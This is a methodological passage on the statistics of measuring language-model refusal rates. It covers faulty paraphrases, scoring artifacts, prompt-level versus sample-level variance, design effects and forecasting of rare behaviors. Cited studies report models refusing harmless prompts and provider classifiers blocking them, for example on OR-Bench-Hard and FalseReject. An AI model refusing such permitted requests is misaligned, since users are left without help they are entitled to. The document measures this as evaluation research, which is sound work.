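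*State of What Art?* (2024), by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, has the best counts of faulty paraphrases. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions by direct rephrasing, by a chain of steps within one prompt, and by the same steps split over three calls. A member of the group then read every paraphrase and found that 90% were correct for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a harder set.

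No method was reliably best. The single-prompt chain produced the highest share of correct paraphrases of any method on LMENTRY (96%) but the lowest on BIG-bench Hard (81%). A second person reread 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first on more than 90% of them. Because most paraphrases were correct, the two would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.49 on BIG-bench Hard, so even people don't always agree on whether two instructions are equivalent.

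Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that manual checking was unnecessary for comparing models over roughly 200 paraphrases per task. A few faulty paraphrases hardly change an average over that many, but a single one can noticeably change an average over five. If each of five variants independently has a 10% to 16% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is 41% to 58%.

Romanou and colleagues report a far better result, with 99.8% of the cases they checked keeping all the crucial information. Their variants included typos, extra spaces and added quotation marks as well as paraphrases, and their criterion concerns only the answer. A language model did much of the checking, on 100 cases for each combination of benchmark and edit type. For the edits most likely to damage meaning, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labeled 35 cases per combination. GPT-4o both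 wrote the paraphrases and judged them, so it may have approved some of its own mistakes, although people reviewed paraphrases as well. Models have improved since 2023, but a 99.8% rate under this criterion doesn't carry over to refusals.

If a set is too large to read in full, a person can estimate an upper bound on the share of faulty variants by reading a random sample. Suppose she reads 100 variants and finds nothing wrong. If 3% of the set were faulty, this would happen about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$), so she can be fairly confident that the share is below 3%. In a set of 10,000, nearly 300 variants could still change the request.

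### Many paraphrases from one generator

A language model asked for ten paraphrases tends to produce some that hardly differ. Suppose groups of nearly identical wordings make up shares $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ of the set, and wordings in the same group have the same refusal rate. If the groups are independent draws, prompt-level variance $B$ then contributes

$$B\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots)$$

to the variance of the average, where ten independent variants would contribute $B/10$. If six of the ten are near-copies and the other four are distinct, the sum of squares is $0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.40$. The set then contains as much information as 2.5 independent variants, and a tester who divides by ten will report too narrow an interval.

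Two variants can both differ from the seed and still be nearly identical to each other. A filter that compares each variant only with the seed will miss these near-duplicates, so it also has to compare the variants with one another.

Removing duplicates is not always right. If the population is defined as whatever the generator produces, a wording it produces six times in ten should have more weight than one it produces once. Deleting the copies weights every distinct wording equally, which changes the estimand. A strict filter can also discard useful one-word edits, which are the easiest for a person to verify. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction, Flan-T5-large's average performance fell by 28%, while that of the larger Flan-T5-XL rose by 46%.

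Even without duplicates, one generator covers only some of the ways people word prompts. Romanou and colleagues compared the worst paraphrase with the worst word-level edit (such as typos and merged or split words) across six multiple-choice benchmarks. For seven of the eight models, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average, while the worst word-level edit lowered it by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The exception was GPT-5, tested with minimal reasoning, which lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing.

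They offer two explanations for the small effect of paraphrases. The models may be robust to rewording, or paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to handle because they standardize the text and resemble what models write. These data can't distinguish between the two, but the second is a serious worry for anyone estimating how a model treats actual users, who write fragments, misspell words and leave things out. Buscemi and colleagues similarly note that GPT-4o may have had a slight advantage in their study because it wrote the paraphrases and was also one of the models tested.

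Using several rewriting strategies, as *Beyond Prompt Engineering* did, widens the range of wordings, but all the variants still come from one model, which tends to favor certain phrasings. Adding a second generator helps somewhat more. It is better to compare the variants with wordings that people wrote, taken from user logs or from volunteers who read a description of the situation and write their own question. If refusal rates vary more across the human wordings than across the generated ones, the generated set understates the prompt-level variance.

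### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. Many studies search a response for an exact pattern, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options without letting it write an answer. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong because its form is unexpected, and the form depends on the prompt. They had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates, ran seven models on six benchmarks, and replaced the rigid scoring with a language model that judged whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning.

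Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute prompt sensitivity to underspecified prompts. Older studies often gave the model a text to classify without stating the task or the allowed labels, so the label probabilities were tiny and the choice between labels was close to random. Pecher and colleagues compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that included explicit instructions.

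Messing tested three models with five prompt variants on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until they were cut off. He excluded that variant because it didn't keep the answer format constant, as required. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have made prompts look like the main source of uncertainty in the average score.

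| Case | Effect of prompts before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues: Gemma-2 on science questions, rigid scoring replaced by a judge | Standard deviation across templates of 28 points | 0.5 points |
| Pecher and colleagues: LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU, instructions added | Standard deviation across prompts of 14.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Messing: MMLU, one variant excluded | 70% of the variance of the average score | 2.7% |

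The table shows some of Pecher and colleagues' most dramatic results, and adding instructions helped less consistently in the rest of their tests. On a news classification task, explicit prompts gave lower accuracy than minimal ones when the researchers compared label probabilities. They tested only LLaMA-family models with at most 13 billion parameters. They acknowledge that other studies found large effects with well-specified prompts, though often from larger changes in wording. They conclude that underspecification is a significant cause of measured sensitivity, but not necessarily the only one.

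A model's average accuracy can stay stable across templates even when its correctness on individual questions changes, as Hua and colleagues found using human labels. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, and for 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates matter little, but on the other 27% of questions overall, answers were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. A few of these differences may be labeling mistakes, since one wrong label among the 12 is enough to make a question look inconsistent. The rest probably canceled out in the average, with each template producing right answers to some of these questions and wrong answers to others.

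### What is left for refusal rates

Scoring artifacts occur in refusal studies too. Anonto and colleagues labeled a response as a refusal if it contained cues such as "can't" or "sorry". Suppose a variant of the invented question adds that the user is about to lose an unsaved essay. A model might begin with "Sorry to hear that" and then explain how to close the program. A keyword search would count this as a refusal, so the variant would raise the measured refusal rate only by causing more scoring errors.

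Demanding a strict answer format can have the opposite effect. When Buscemi and colleagues couldn't process an answer, they retried the test up to three times and discarded it if the retries also failed. In 14.3% of their test batches, more than 10% of the tests failed this way. A model that declines to answer usually does so in ordinary prose, even if the prompt asks for a letter or a number. A refusal study with the same rule would discard many of the refusals it was meant to count, and more of them under templates with stricter formats.

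A tester can fix both problems by using a judge that reads the whole response and by deciding in advance how to count clarifying questions, partial answers and cut-off text. She should be more cautious about fixing underspecified prompts. A classification test can reasonably list the allowed labels, but people who ask a chatbot for help often leave out their reasons and circumstances. If users write prompts like "how to kill frozen program", those prompts belong in the population, even if the model refuses them and answers a longer, politer version.

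The artifact objection doesn't apply when a person can read both responses and see that the model helped with one wording and declined the other, because no change of scoring would make those responses agree. At temperatures above zero, though, a researcher needs repeated samples to rule out chance. She should also read responses from the variants with the highest and lowest refusal rates before attributing the spread to wording. If one of those variants breaks an equivalence rule she wrote down before the test, she can report the result with and without it, as Messing did.

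## How much the rate differs from prompt to prompt

Each prompt in a tester's population has its own per-prompt rate, and the behavior rate is the mean of the distribution of these rates. Two models can have the same mean and still give users very different experiences, because one may refuse every prompt occasionally while the other always refuses a few prompts.

### Three models that refuse 10% of the time

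Imagine three models, each with an average refusal rate of 10%. The uniform model refuses every prompt 10% of the time. The all-or-nothing model always refuses one prompt in ten and always answers the rest. The skewed model almost never refuses about half of the prompts, usually refuses a few others, and falls in between on the rest.

A user who gets a refusal from the uniform model can send the same prompt again, and nine times in ten she will get an answer. Resending never works with the all-or-nothing model, so she has to reword her question. With the skewed model, a second try fails 40% of the time. This is well above the 10% average because prompts with high rates produce most of the refusals, so a prompt that has just produced one probably has a high rate. In general, if $p$ is the rate of a randomly drawn prompt, a second try after a refusal fails with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$.

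| Model (invented) | Chance that a second try fails | Prompts with both refusals and answers in 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 41% |
| Skewed | 40% | 25% |
| All-or-nothing | 100% | 0% |

An evaluator could take all her samples of the uniform model from one prompt. For the all-or-nothing model, she needs only one sample per prompt, but 35% of the time, ten randomly drawn prompts would include none that trigger the behavior.

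To find out which kind of model she has, she needs repeated samples from at least some prompts. If she draws prompts at random and takes one sample from each, each sample independently has a 10% chance of being a refusal under all three models, so the results look the same.

### A beta distribution for the rates

The beta distribution is a convenient description of quantities between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its density at a rate $p$ is proportional to

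$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}.$$

The mean is $a/(a+b)$. For a given mean, the sum $a+b$ controls the spread. As the sum grows, the rates concentrate around the mean and the distribution approaches the uniform model. As the sum shrinks toward zero, the rates move toward 0 and 1 and the distribution approaches the all-or-nothing model.

The skewed model has $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.8$, written Beta(0.2, 1.8), which gives a mean of $0.2/2 = 10\%$. Later calculations reuse this invented distribution. It is roughly what one might guess from the ten prompts in the invented study, where most rates were low and one reached 50%.

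| Per-prompt refusal rate, Beta(0.2, 1.8) (invented) | Share of prompts | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 47% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 26% | 11% |
| 10% to 50% | 22% | 54% |
| Above 50% | 5% | 34% |

The median prompt has a rate of 1.4%, so the 10% average describes very few prompts well. About 42% of prompts would produce at least one refusal in 20 samples, compared with 88% under the uniform model.

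*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a beta distribution, in this case to model how an attack's success rate varies across harmful requests. The beta distribution is mainly a convenient choice. For example, it can't represent a model that never refuses 60% of prompts and refuses each of the others about a third of the time.

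### How often labels change between seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested 876 harmful prompts on four small open models from 2024 and 2025. Each model received every prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed initializes the random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new sample. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A prompt counted as flipping if a model's five responses to it at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

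| Share of prompts that flipped, by temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These flip rates are much lower than they would be if every prompt had the same refusal rate. Llama refused 79% of the time across all temperatures. If it had refused every prompt at that rate, about 69% of prompts would have flipped in five samples, but even at temperature 1 only 24% did. Most prompts must have had refusal rates near 0% or 100%.

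The unstable prompts also clustered by subject. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels across all temperatures agreed. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen assigned subjects by keyword, so the groupings are approximate, but models are plausibly least consistent where their training gives no clear answer.

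Some flips depend on having three labels. Over all 20 runs of each prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average across the models. The average falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The flip rate also rises with the number of samples per prompt, because a prompt with a 2% refusal rate will usually look consistent in five samples but not in 200. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of samples per prompt are therefore not comparable.

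### Why labels still change at temperature zero

The judge caused some of the flips at temperature zero, where sampling involves no random draw. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text on all five seeds, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips. If it were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would produce about 51 flips by itself. This extrapolation is rough, and the same check on Llama found only one case in 643, but Qwen 2.5's 9.2% may mostly reflect the judge.

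The responses varied too. Llama gave identical text on all five seeds for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of addition. Servers save time by processing several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Willison (2025) quotes, the main reason hosted models give varying results is that batch sizes change with server load.

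A tiny rounding difference matters only if two tokens are almost tied for the top score. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found a median gap of 0.125 between the two scores at the points where changing the batch size changed the chosen token. By the softmax formula, two tokens with that gap would have relative probabilities of about 53% and 47% at temperature 1. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the response can diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this divergence is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering.

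The effect isn't universal. In *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical agents, measured run-to-run noise fell to zero at temperature zero for three of the four models run locally. It stayed slightly above zero for the fourth and for a model hosted by an outside company. Software that keeps the order of addition fixed also exists, but it runs more slowly.

A hosted model that gives identical responses at temperature zero may still give a different one later. If a tester sends five copies of a prompt within a minute, the server's load may barely change, so the five answers could match each other but differ from the one she would get the next day.

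### First refusals from production models

Larsen's models are small and fairly old. Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study of persuasion, includes a baseline screen of current production models. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, once each, and counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models agreed.

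Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 0.7% of the supposedly harmless prompts in a set called CoCoNot and 45.2% of those in another set, FalseReject, so an overall refusal rate depends heavily on how the sets are weighted.

Jordan then took every prompt outside the harmful sets that had produced a refusal and sent it four more times. A prompt counted as mixed if these four samples included both a refusal and an answer, provided the judges agreed on at least three of the four. The share of mixed prompts ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under Beta(0.2, 1.8), about 65% of prompts that had just produced a refusal would give mixed results in four more samples. The production models seem much closer than the invented one to either always refusing or always answering a given prompt.

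The mixed share leaves out prompts that gave a refusal in the first round and four answers in the second, although the model clearly changed its response. The uniform model would produce many such prompts, so a low mixed share is not enough to rule it out, but Jordan reports that a first refusal is usually stable. The treatment of disputed responses matters more, because judges disagree most about borderline responses, and leaving those out removes many of the cases where a model is most likely to switch between refusing and answering. Other reasonable rules put GPT-5.6 Sol's share anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1%, and the most permissive rule gives 22% to 35% across all six models, still well below 65%. Jordan advises against using these figures to rank models.

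The screen also separated written refusals from blocks, in which the provider's own classifier stops a request before or during the model's response. Claude Opus 5 wrote refusals to 790 prompts, the fewest of the six models, but Anthropic's classifier blocked another 794. With blocks included, its total is the third highest. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and Opus 5 declined 6.2%. OpenAI's systems blocked 146 prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no blocks.

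A study of what users experience should count both blocks and written refusals, because either one leaves the user without an answer. A study of the model should count only written refusals and also report how many prompts never got a response from the model, because those prompts are probably not a random subset.

### Why a few samples exaggerate the spread

A tester never observes the true per-prompt rates, only the share of refusals in her samples. Suppose she takes five samples per prompt from the uniform model, which has a 10% refusal rate on every prompt. About 59% of prompts give no refusals, 33% give one, and 8% give two or more, so her estimated rates are 0%, 20%, and 40% or higher. She might conclude that the model is very sensitive to wording, although the true rate is the same for every prompt.

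When the true rates do differ, the observed rates vary both because the prompts differ and because each prompt's samples are random. The random sampling still adds variance equal to the sample-level variance divided by the number of samples per prompt.

| Samples per prompt, Beta(0.2, 1.8) (invented) | Standard deviation of observed rates | Prompts with no refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 points | 90% |
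| 5 | 20.5 points | 74% |
| 20 | 18.2 points | 58% |
| 100 | 17.5 points | 43% |
| Unlimited (true rates) | 17.3 points | 0% |

The highest observed rates overstate the true ones the most. With five samples per prompt, about 1% of prompts would give five refusals out of five. Their true rates average 74%, so if the tester reran them, most would give fewer refusals even if the model had not changed.

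*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) gives an example in which models played repeated games under assigned personas, with six runs per prompt. The observed proportions, taken at face value, put 86% to 96% of the variation between prompts. A Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumed distribution and updates it with the data, gave median estimates of 63% to 71%. Under other starting assumptions, the medians ranged from 47% to 83%. Six runs per prompt were enough to establish that the prompts differed substantially, but not to determine what share of the variation lay between them.

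### What the tail implies for rare behaviors

The distribution of rates across prompts matters most for rare and serious behaviors. Suppose a behavior has an average rate of 1 in 10,000, and a tester takes 100 samples from each of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts. If every prompt has that same rate, she can expect to see the behavior about ten times. If instead one prompt in 10,000 always triggers it and the rest never do, she has about a 90% chance of drawing no triggering prompts and never seeing the behavior.

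Low but nonzero rates are more informative than this extreme case. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest per-prompt rates in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment. Let $Q(n)$ be the rate that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. They estimate the constants by fitting a straight line, on suitably transformed scales, to the ten highest rates in the test.

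Suppose one prompt in 100 has a rate above 0.01% ($10^{-4}$) and one in 1,000 has a rate above 0.1% ($10^{-3}$). Making $n$ ten times as large reduces the exponent from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives an exponent of about 1.69, so the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 has a rate above 2%, although the tester's set of 1,000 contains no such prompt.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 queries, written by a language model, that requested information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it from the tested model's token probabilities without drawing samples. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low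 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the rates instead of only the highest ones. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that only reports zero incidents gives no estimate of the highest rate.

The method requires test prompts that come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examined a 2025 forecast that also extrapolates from the highest scores. For all eleven models tested, the forecast underestimated the probability that a response to a real user prompt marked as toxic would start with an offensive word. The paper also proves that such forecasts can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in deployment, since a curve fitted to the other prompts can't show how the model responds to the missing kind.

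Rare responses to a known prompt are easier to study. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the results to match the original. This method needs fewer samples per prompt, but the tester still has to find the prompts.

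## Separating prompt-level from sample-level variance

The variance of refusal labels is the sum of a prompt-level part and a sample-level part, and a tester can estimate both by sampling each prompt more than once.

### The two-part split

Suppose we draw a prompt at random and take one sample from it. Let $Y$ be 1 if the sample is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the prompt's true refusal rate. Across prompts, $p$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, which is the prompt-level variance that earlier formulas wrote as $B$.

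By the law of total variance, the variance of $Y$ equals the variance of its mean given the prompt, plus the average of its variance given the prompt. For a prompt with rate $p$, the mean of $Y$ is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)].$$

The left side is $\mu(1-\mu)$ because $Y$ is a 1-or-0 label with mean $\mu$, so the sample-level variance $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ equals $\mu(1-\mu) - \tau^2$.

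The average rate thus fixes the total variance, and models with the same average can differ only in how that total divides between the prompt level and the sample level. At a 10% average, the total is 0.09, which is all sample-level variance for the uniform model and all prompt-level variance for the all-or-nothing model. The invented Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution has a prompt-level variance of $\tau^2 = 0.03$ and a sample-level variance of 0.06.

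Changing the temperature can shift variance between the prompt level and the sample level. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined score differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark. Most of the noise came from sampling at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total noise was similar.

### The variance of the estimate

Now suppose the tester draws $m$ prompts and takes $k$ samples from each. Given a prompt's true rate $p$, its observed rate has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/k$. Applying the law of total variance again, the observed rate of a random prompt has variance $\tau^2 + [\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2]/k$. Her estimate $\hat\mu$ averages $m$ such rates, which gives the earlier formula for a population of prompts, now in terms of $\mu$ and $\tau^2$:

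$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{mk}.$$

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula for one prompt's average in a safety test with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws, which is false if they include a batch of near-identical paraphrases. It also assumes that the samples from any one prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed, which is false if the server returns a stored answer to a repeated prompt.

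Take the invented study again, but spread its 1,000 samples over 50 prompts with 20 samples each, and let the true rates follow Beta(0.2, 1.8). The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.03}{50} + \frac{0.06}{1000} = 0.00060 + 0.00006 = 0.00066,$$

and the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. The simple formula for independent samples gives 0.95 points.

The floor for 50 prompts, $\sqrt{\tau^2/m}$, is 2.4 points, so 20 samples per prompt already bring her close to it.

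| Samples per prompt, 50 prompts (invented) | Total samples | Standard error | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 250 | 2.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.6 points | 0.95 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2.5 points | 0.42 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.4 points | 0 |

Going from 20 to 100 samples per prompt requires 4,000 extra samples and lowers the standard error by about 0.1 points. The simple formula overstates this benefit, since the standard error it gives falls by more than half.

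*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) derives the same kind of variance floor for a training loss averaged over several responses to each prompt. The floor exists because the responses share prompts. If each response had its own independently drawn prompt, the whole variance would shrink as the number of responses grew.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation is the prompt-level share of the total variance:

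$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is also the correlation between two samples from the same prompt. Both are refusals with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$, so their covariance is $\mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mu^2 = \tau^2$. Each has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, and dividing the covariance by this variance gives $\rho$.

In the invented study, $\rho = 0.03/0.09 = 1/3$. This explains why a refused prompt is refused again 40% of the time when resent under Beta(0.2, 1.8), since the chance of a second refusal is $\mu + \rho(1-\mu) = 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4$.

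Substituting $\rho$ into the variance of the estimate gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{mk}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The fraction is the variance for $mk$ independent samples, and the bracket is the design effect. With 20 samples per prompt and $\rho = 1/3$, the design effect is $1 + 19/3$, or about 7.3. Dividing 1,000 samples by this gives an effective sample size of about 136, so the 1,000 samples are about as informative as 136 samples from 136 different prompts.

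| Model with a 10% average (invented), 50 prompts × 20 samples | $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate on every prompt | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 1/3 | 7.3 | 136 | 2.6 points |
| Always or never refuses a given prompt | 1 | 20 | 50 | 4.2 points |

An intraclass correlation of one third isn't unusual. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on 213 scenarios, reports values of 0.27 to 0.31 for whether the agent completed its task, though some other metrics had values near zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools.

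Intraclass correlations this high greatly increase the standard error when each question gets many runs. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level. It answered correctly in 44.2% of runs, with an intraclass correlation of 0.629. The simple formula, which they recommend for confidence intervals, gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The design effect is about 41, so the standard error for questions of this kind in general is 7.8 points. Later in the paper, they give the correct two-part formula when they discuss how to divide a budget between questions and runs.

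A high intraclass correlation means that repeated runs of a question mostly agree. It is a reasonable sign of reliability if one wants to know whether a rerun would give the same answer, but it also means that each rerun adds little information about other questions.

The advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the intraclass correlation also rises is too strict. Suppose an update cuts a model's refusal rate from 10% to 5% on every prompt. The intraclass correlation is zero before and after, but the improvement is real.

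### Estimating the prompt-level variance

The tester doesn't know $\tau^2$ and has to estimate it from her counts. Suppose the 50 prompts gave these results.

| Refusals in 20 samples (invented) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 29 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 100 refusals in 1,000 samples. Write $\hat p_i$ for the observed rate of prompt $i$.

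1. Compute the variance of the 50 observed rates, dividing by $m - 1 = 49$. The result is $s^2 = 0.0332$, which still includes sampling noise.
2. Estimate the part due to sampling. Average $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ over the prompts, which gives 0.0575, and divide by $k - 1 = 19$. The result is 0.0030.
3. Subtract: $\hat\tau^2 = 0.0332 - 0.0030 = 0.0302$, or 0.0301 without the intermediate rounding.

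As a formula,

$$\hat\tau^2 = s^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{k-1}.$$

The divisor is $k-1$ rather than $k$ because $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ underestimates $p_i(1-p_i)$ by a factor of $(k-1)/k$ on average. With two samples per prompt, the labels differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the sample-level variance is half the share of prompts on which they disagree. Under Beta(0.2, 1.8), they would disagree on 12% of prompts, which gives a sample-level variance of 0.06.

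She can calculate the standard error of the overall rate without splitting the variance, since $\sqrt{s^2/m}$ gives 2.6 points. She needs the split to judge how much the wording matters or to plan her next study.

Skipping the subtraction can make the estimate of $\tau^2$ badly wrong, and adding prompts doesn't help. Wang tested this on 500 math problems, treating 1,000 real answers per problem from each model as the truth. With five samples per problem, the uncorrected estimate of the problem-level variance in the difference between two models had a typical error of 70%, even with up to 2,000 resampled problems. The error was large because similar models do poorly on the same problems, which leaves little true problem-level variance in the difference.

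The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues print for the variance between tasks also omits the subtraction. The omission hardly matters at 64 runs per task. At eight runs, which they used for one expensive model, it would raise a true intraclass correlation of 0.33 to about 0.38.

Wang also warns against estimating sampling noise by rerunning a whole test a few times and comparing the total scores. In his simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on how much the five answers to each question differed. Both estimates use the same data, but five totals contain much less information than 100 separate sets of five answers.

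### Negative estimates and single samples

The subtraction can give a negative number. If all 50 prompts produced exactly two refusals in 20 samples, $s^2$ would be zero and the estimate would be $-0.09/19$, or about $-0.005$. When every prompt has the same true rate, $s^2$ and the sampling part are equal on average, so the estimate falls below zero about half the time.

A true variance can't be negative, so a tester would normally report a negative estimate as zero. If she is averaging estimates over many models or behaviors, she should keep the negative values until she has taken the average. Replacing them with zero first would shrink the downward errors but not the upward ones, which would make the average too high.

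With one sample per prompt, the estimator is undefined because it divides by $k-1$, which is zero. Each prompt's observed rate is then 0% or 100%, and the variance of these rates estimates only the total variance, $\mu(1-\mu)$. If the average rate is 10%, the total is 0.09, and the data are consistent with any prompt-level variance $\tau^2$ from 0 to 0.09. The standard error of the overall rate is still correct because it doesn't depend on how the total divides into prompt-level and sample-level variance.

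The same problem arises with each additional source of randomness. A tester who runs the judge only once per response can't separate the judge's inconsistency from the model's. *EVA-Bench* therefore ran each scenario five times and had the judge score each run three times.

### Brittlebench: one run for each wording

Brittlebench, the suite of edited benchmark questions from Romanou and colleagues, applies the same law one level up. They split the variance in correctness into a part between questions and a part within each question, across its differently worded versions. They call the second part the prompt component, and its share of the total variance is the model's brittleness score. In this report's terms, a question is a request and its versions are variants, so the prompt component measures how much correctness varies across the variants of one request.

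One study tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with 15 kinds of edit. The prompt component made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models, and more than about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

Answers can vary between questions, between versions of a question, and between runs of the same version. Romanou and colleagues ran each model once on each version, so they could not separate the last two sources of variance. They therefore call their prompt component an upper bound on the variance that the edits cause.

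Such a bound can be loose. If a model guessed correctly half the time on every question, regardless of the wording, its correctness would vary within each question, and nearly all of the variance would count as brittleness even though the edits had no effect.

The actual bound is probably much tighter, because they assume nearly deterministic decoding and ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. But labels can still change between runs at temperature zero. Suppose a model has 75% accuracy, and 4% of its answers change from correct to incorrect or the reverse on a second run. Run-to-run variance would be 0.02 out of a total of 0.19, so about 11 percentage points of the brittleness score would be noise. Rerunning a random subset of the prompts would measure this with little extra compute.

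Harsher edits would also raise the score automatically, as Romanou and colleagues point out, and their default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered. "Half the variance" is therefore a result for these models under this set of edits, not a general estimate of how much wording matters.

The results by benchmark also need careful interpretation. The prompt component accounted for more than half of the variance on both MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar competence on these benchmarks and now differ mainly in robustness. On GPQA, weaker models may be guessing, and their guesses can change with any edit to the prompt.

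### Cultural surveys: seeds and wordings measured apart

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure the two kinds of variation separately. They asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, such as how important God is in one's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers are numbers or choices rather than refusals, but the law of total variance holds for any numerical score.

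The test of seed variation ran each question ten times under one fixed system prompt, the instructions that precede the question. The test of wording variation ran each question once under each of 30 system prompts, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. The nine open-weight models ran at temperature 1 in the seed test and temperature 0 in the wording test.

They then added the two standard deviations and divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the combined noise exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations of model and question for which they could compute it.

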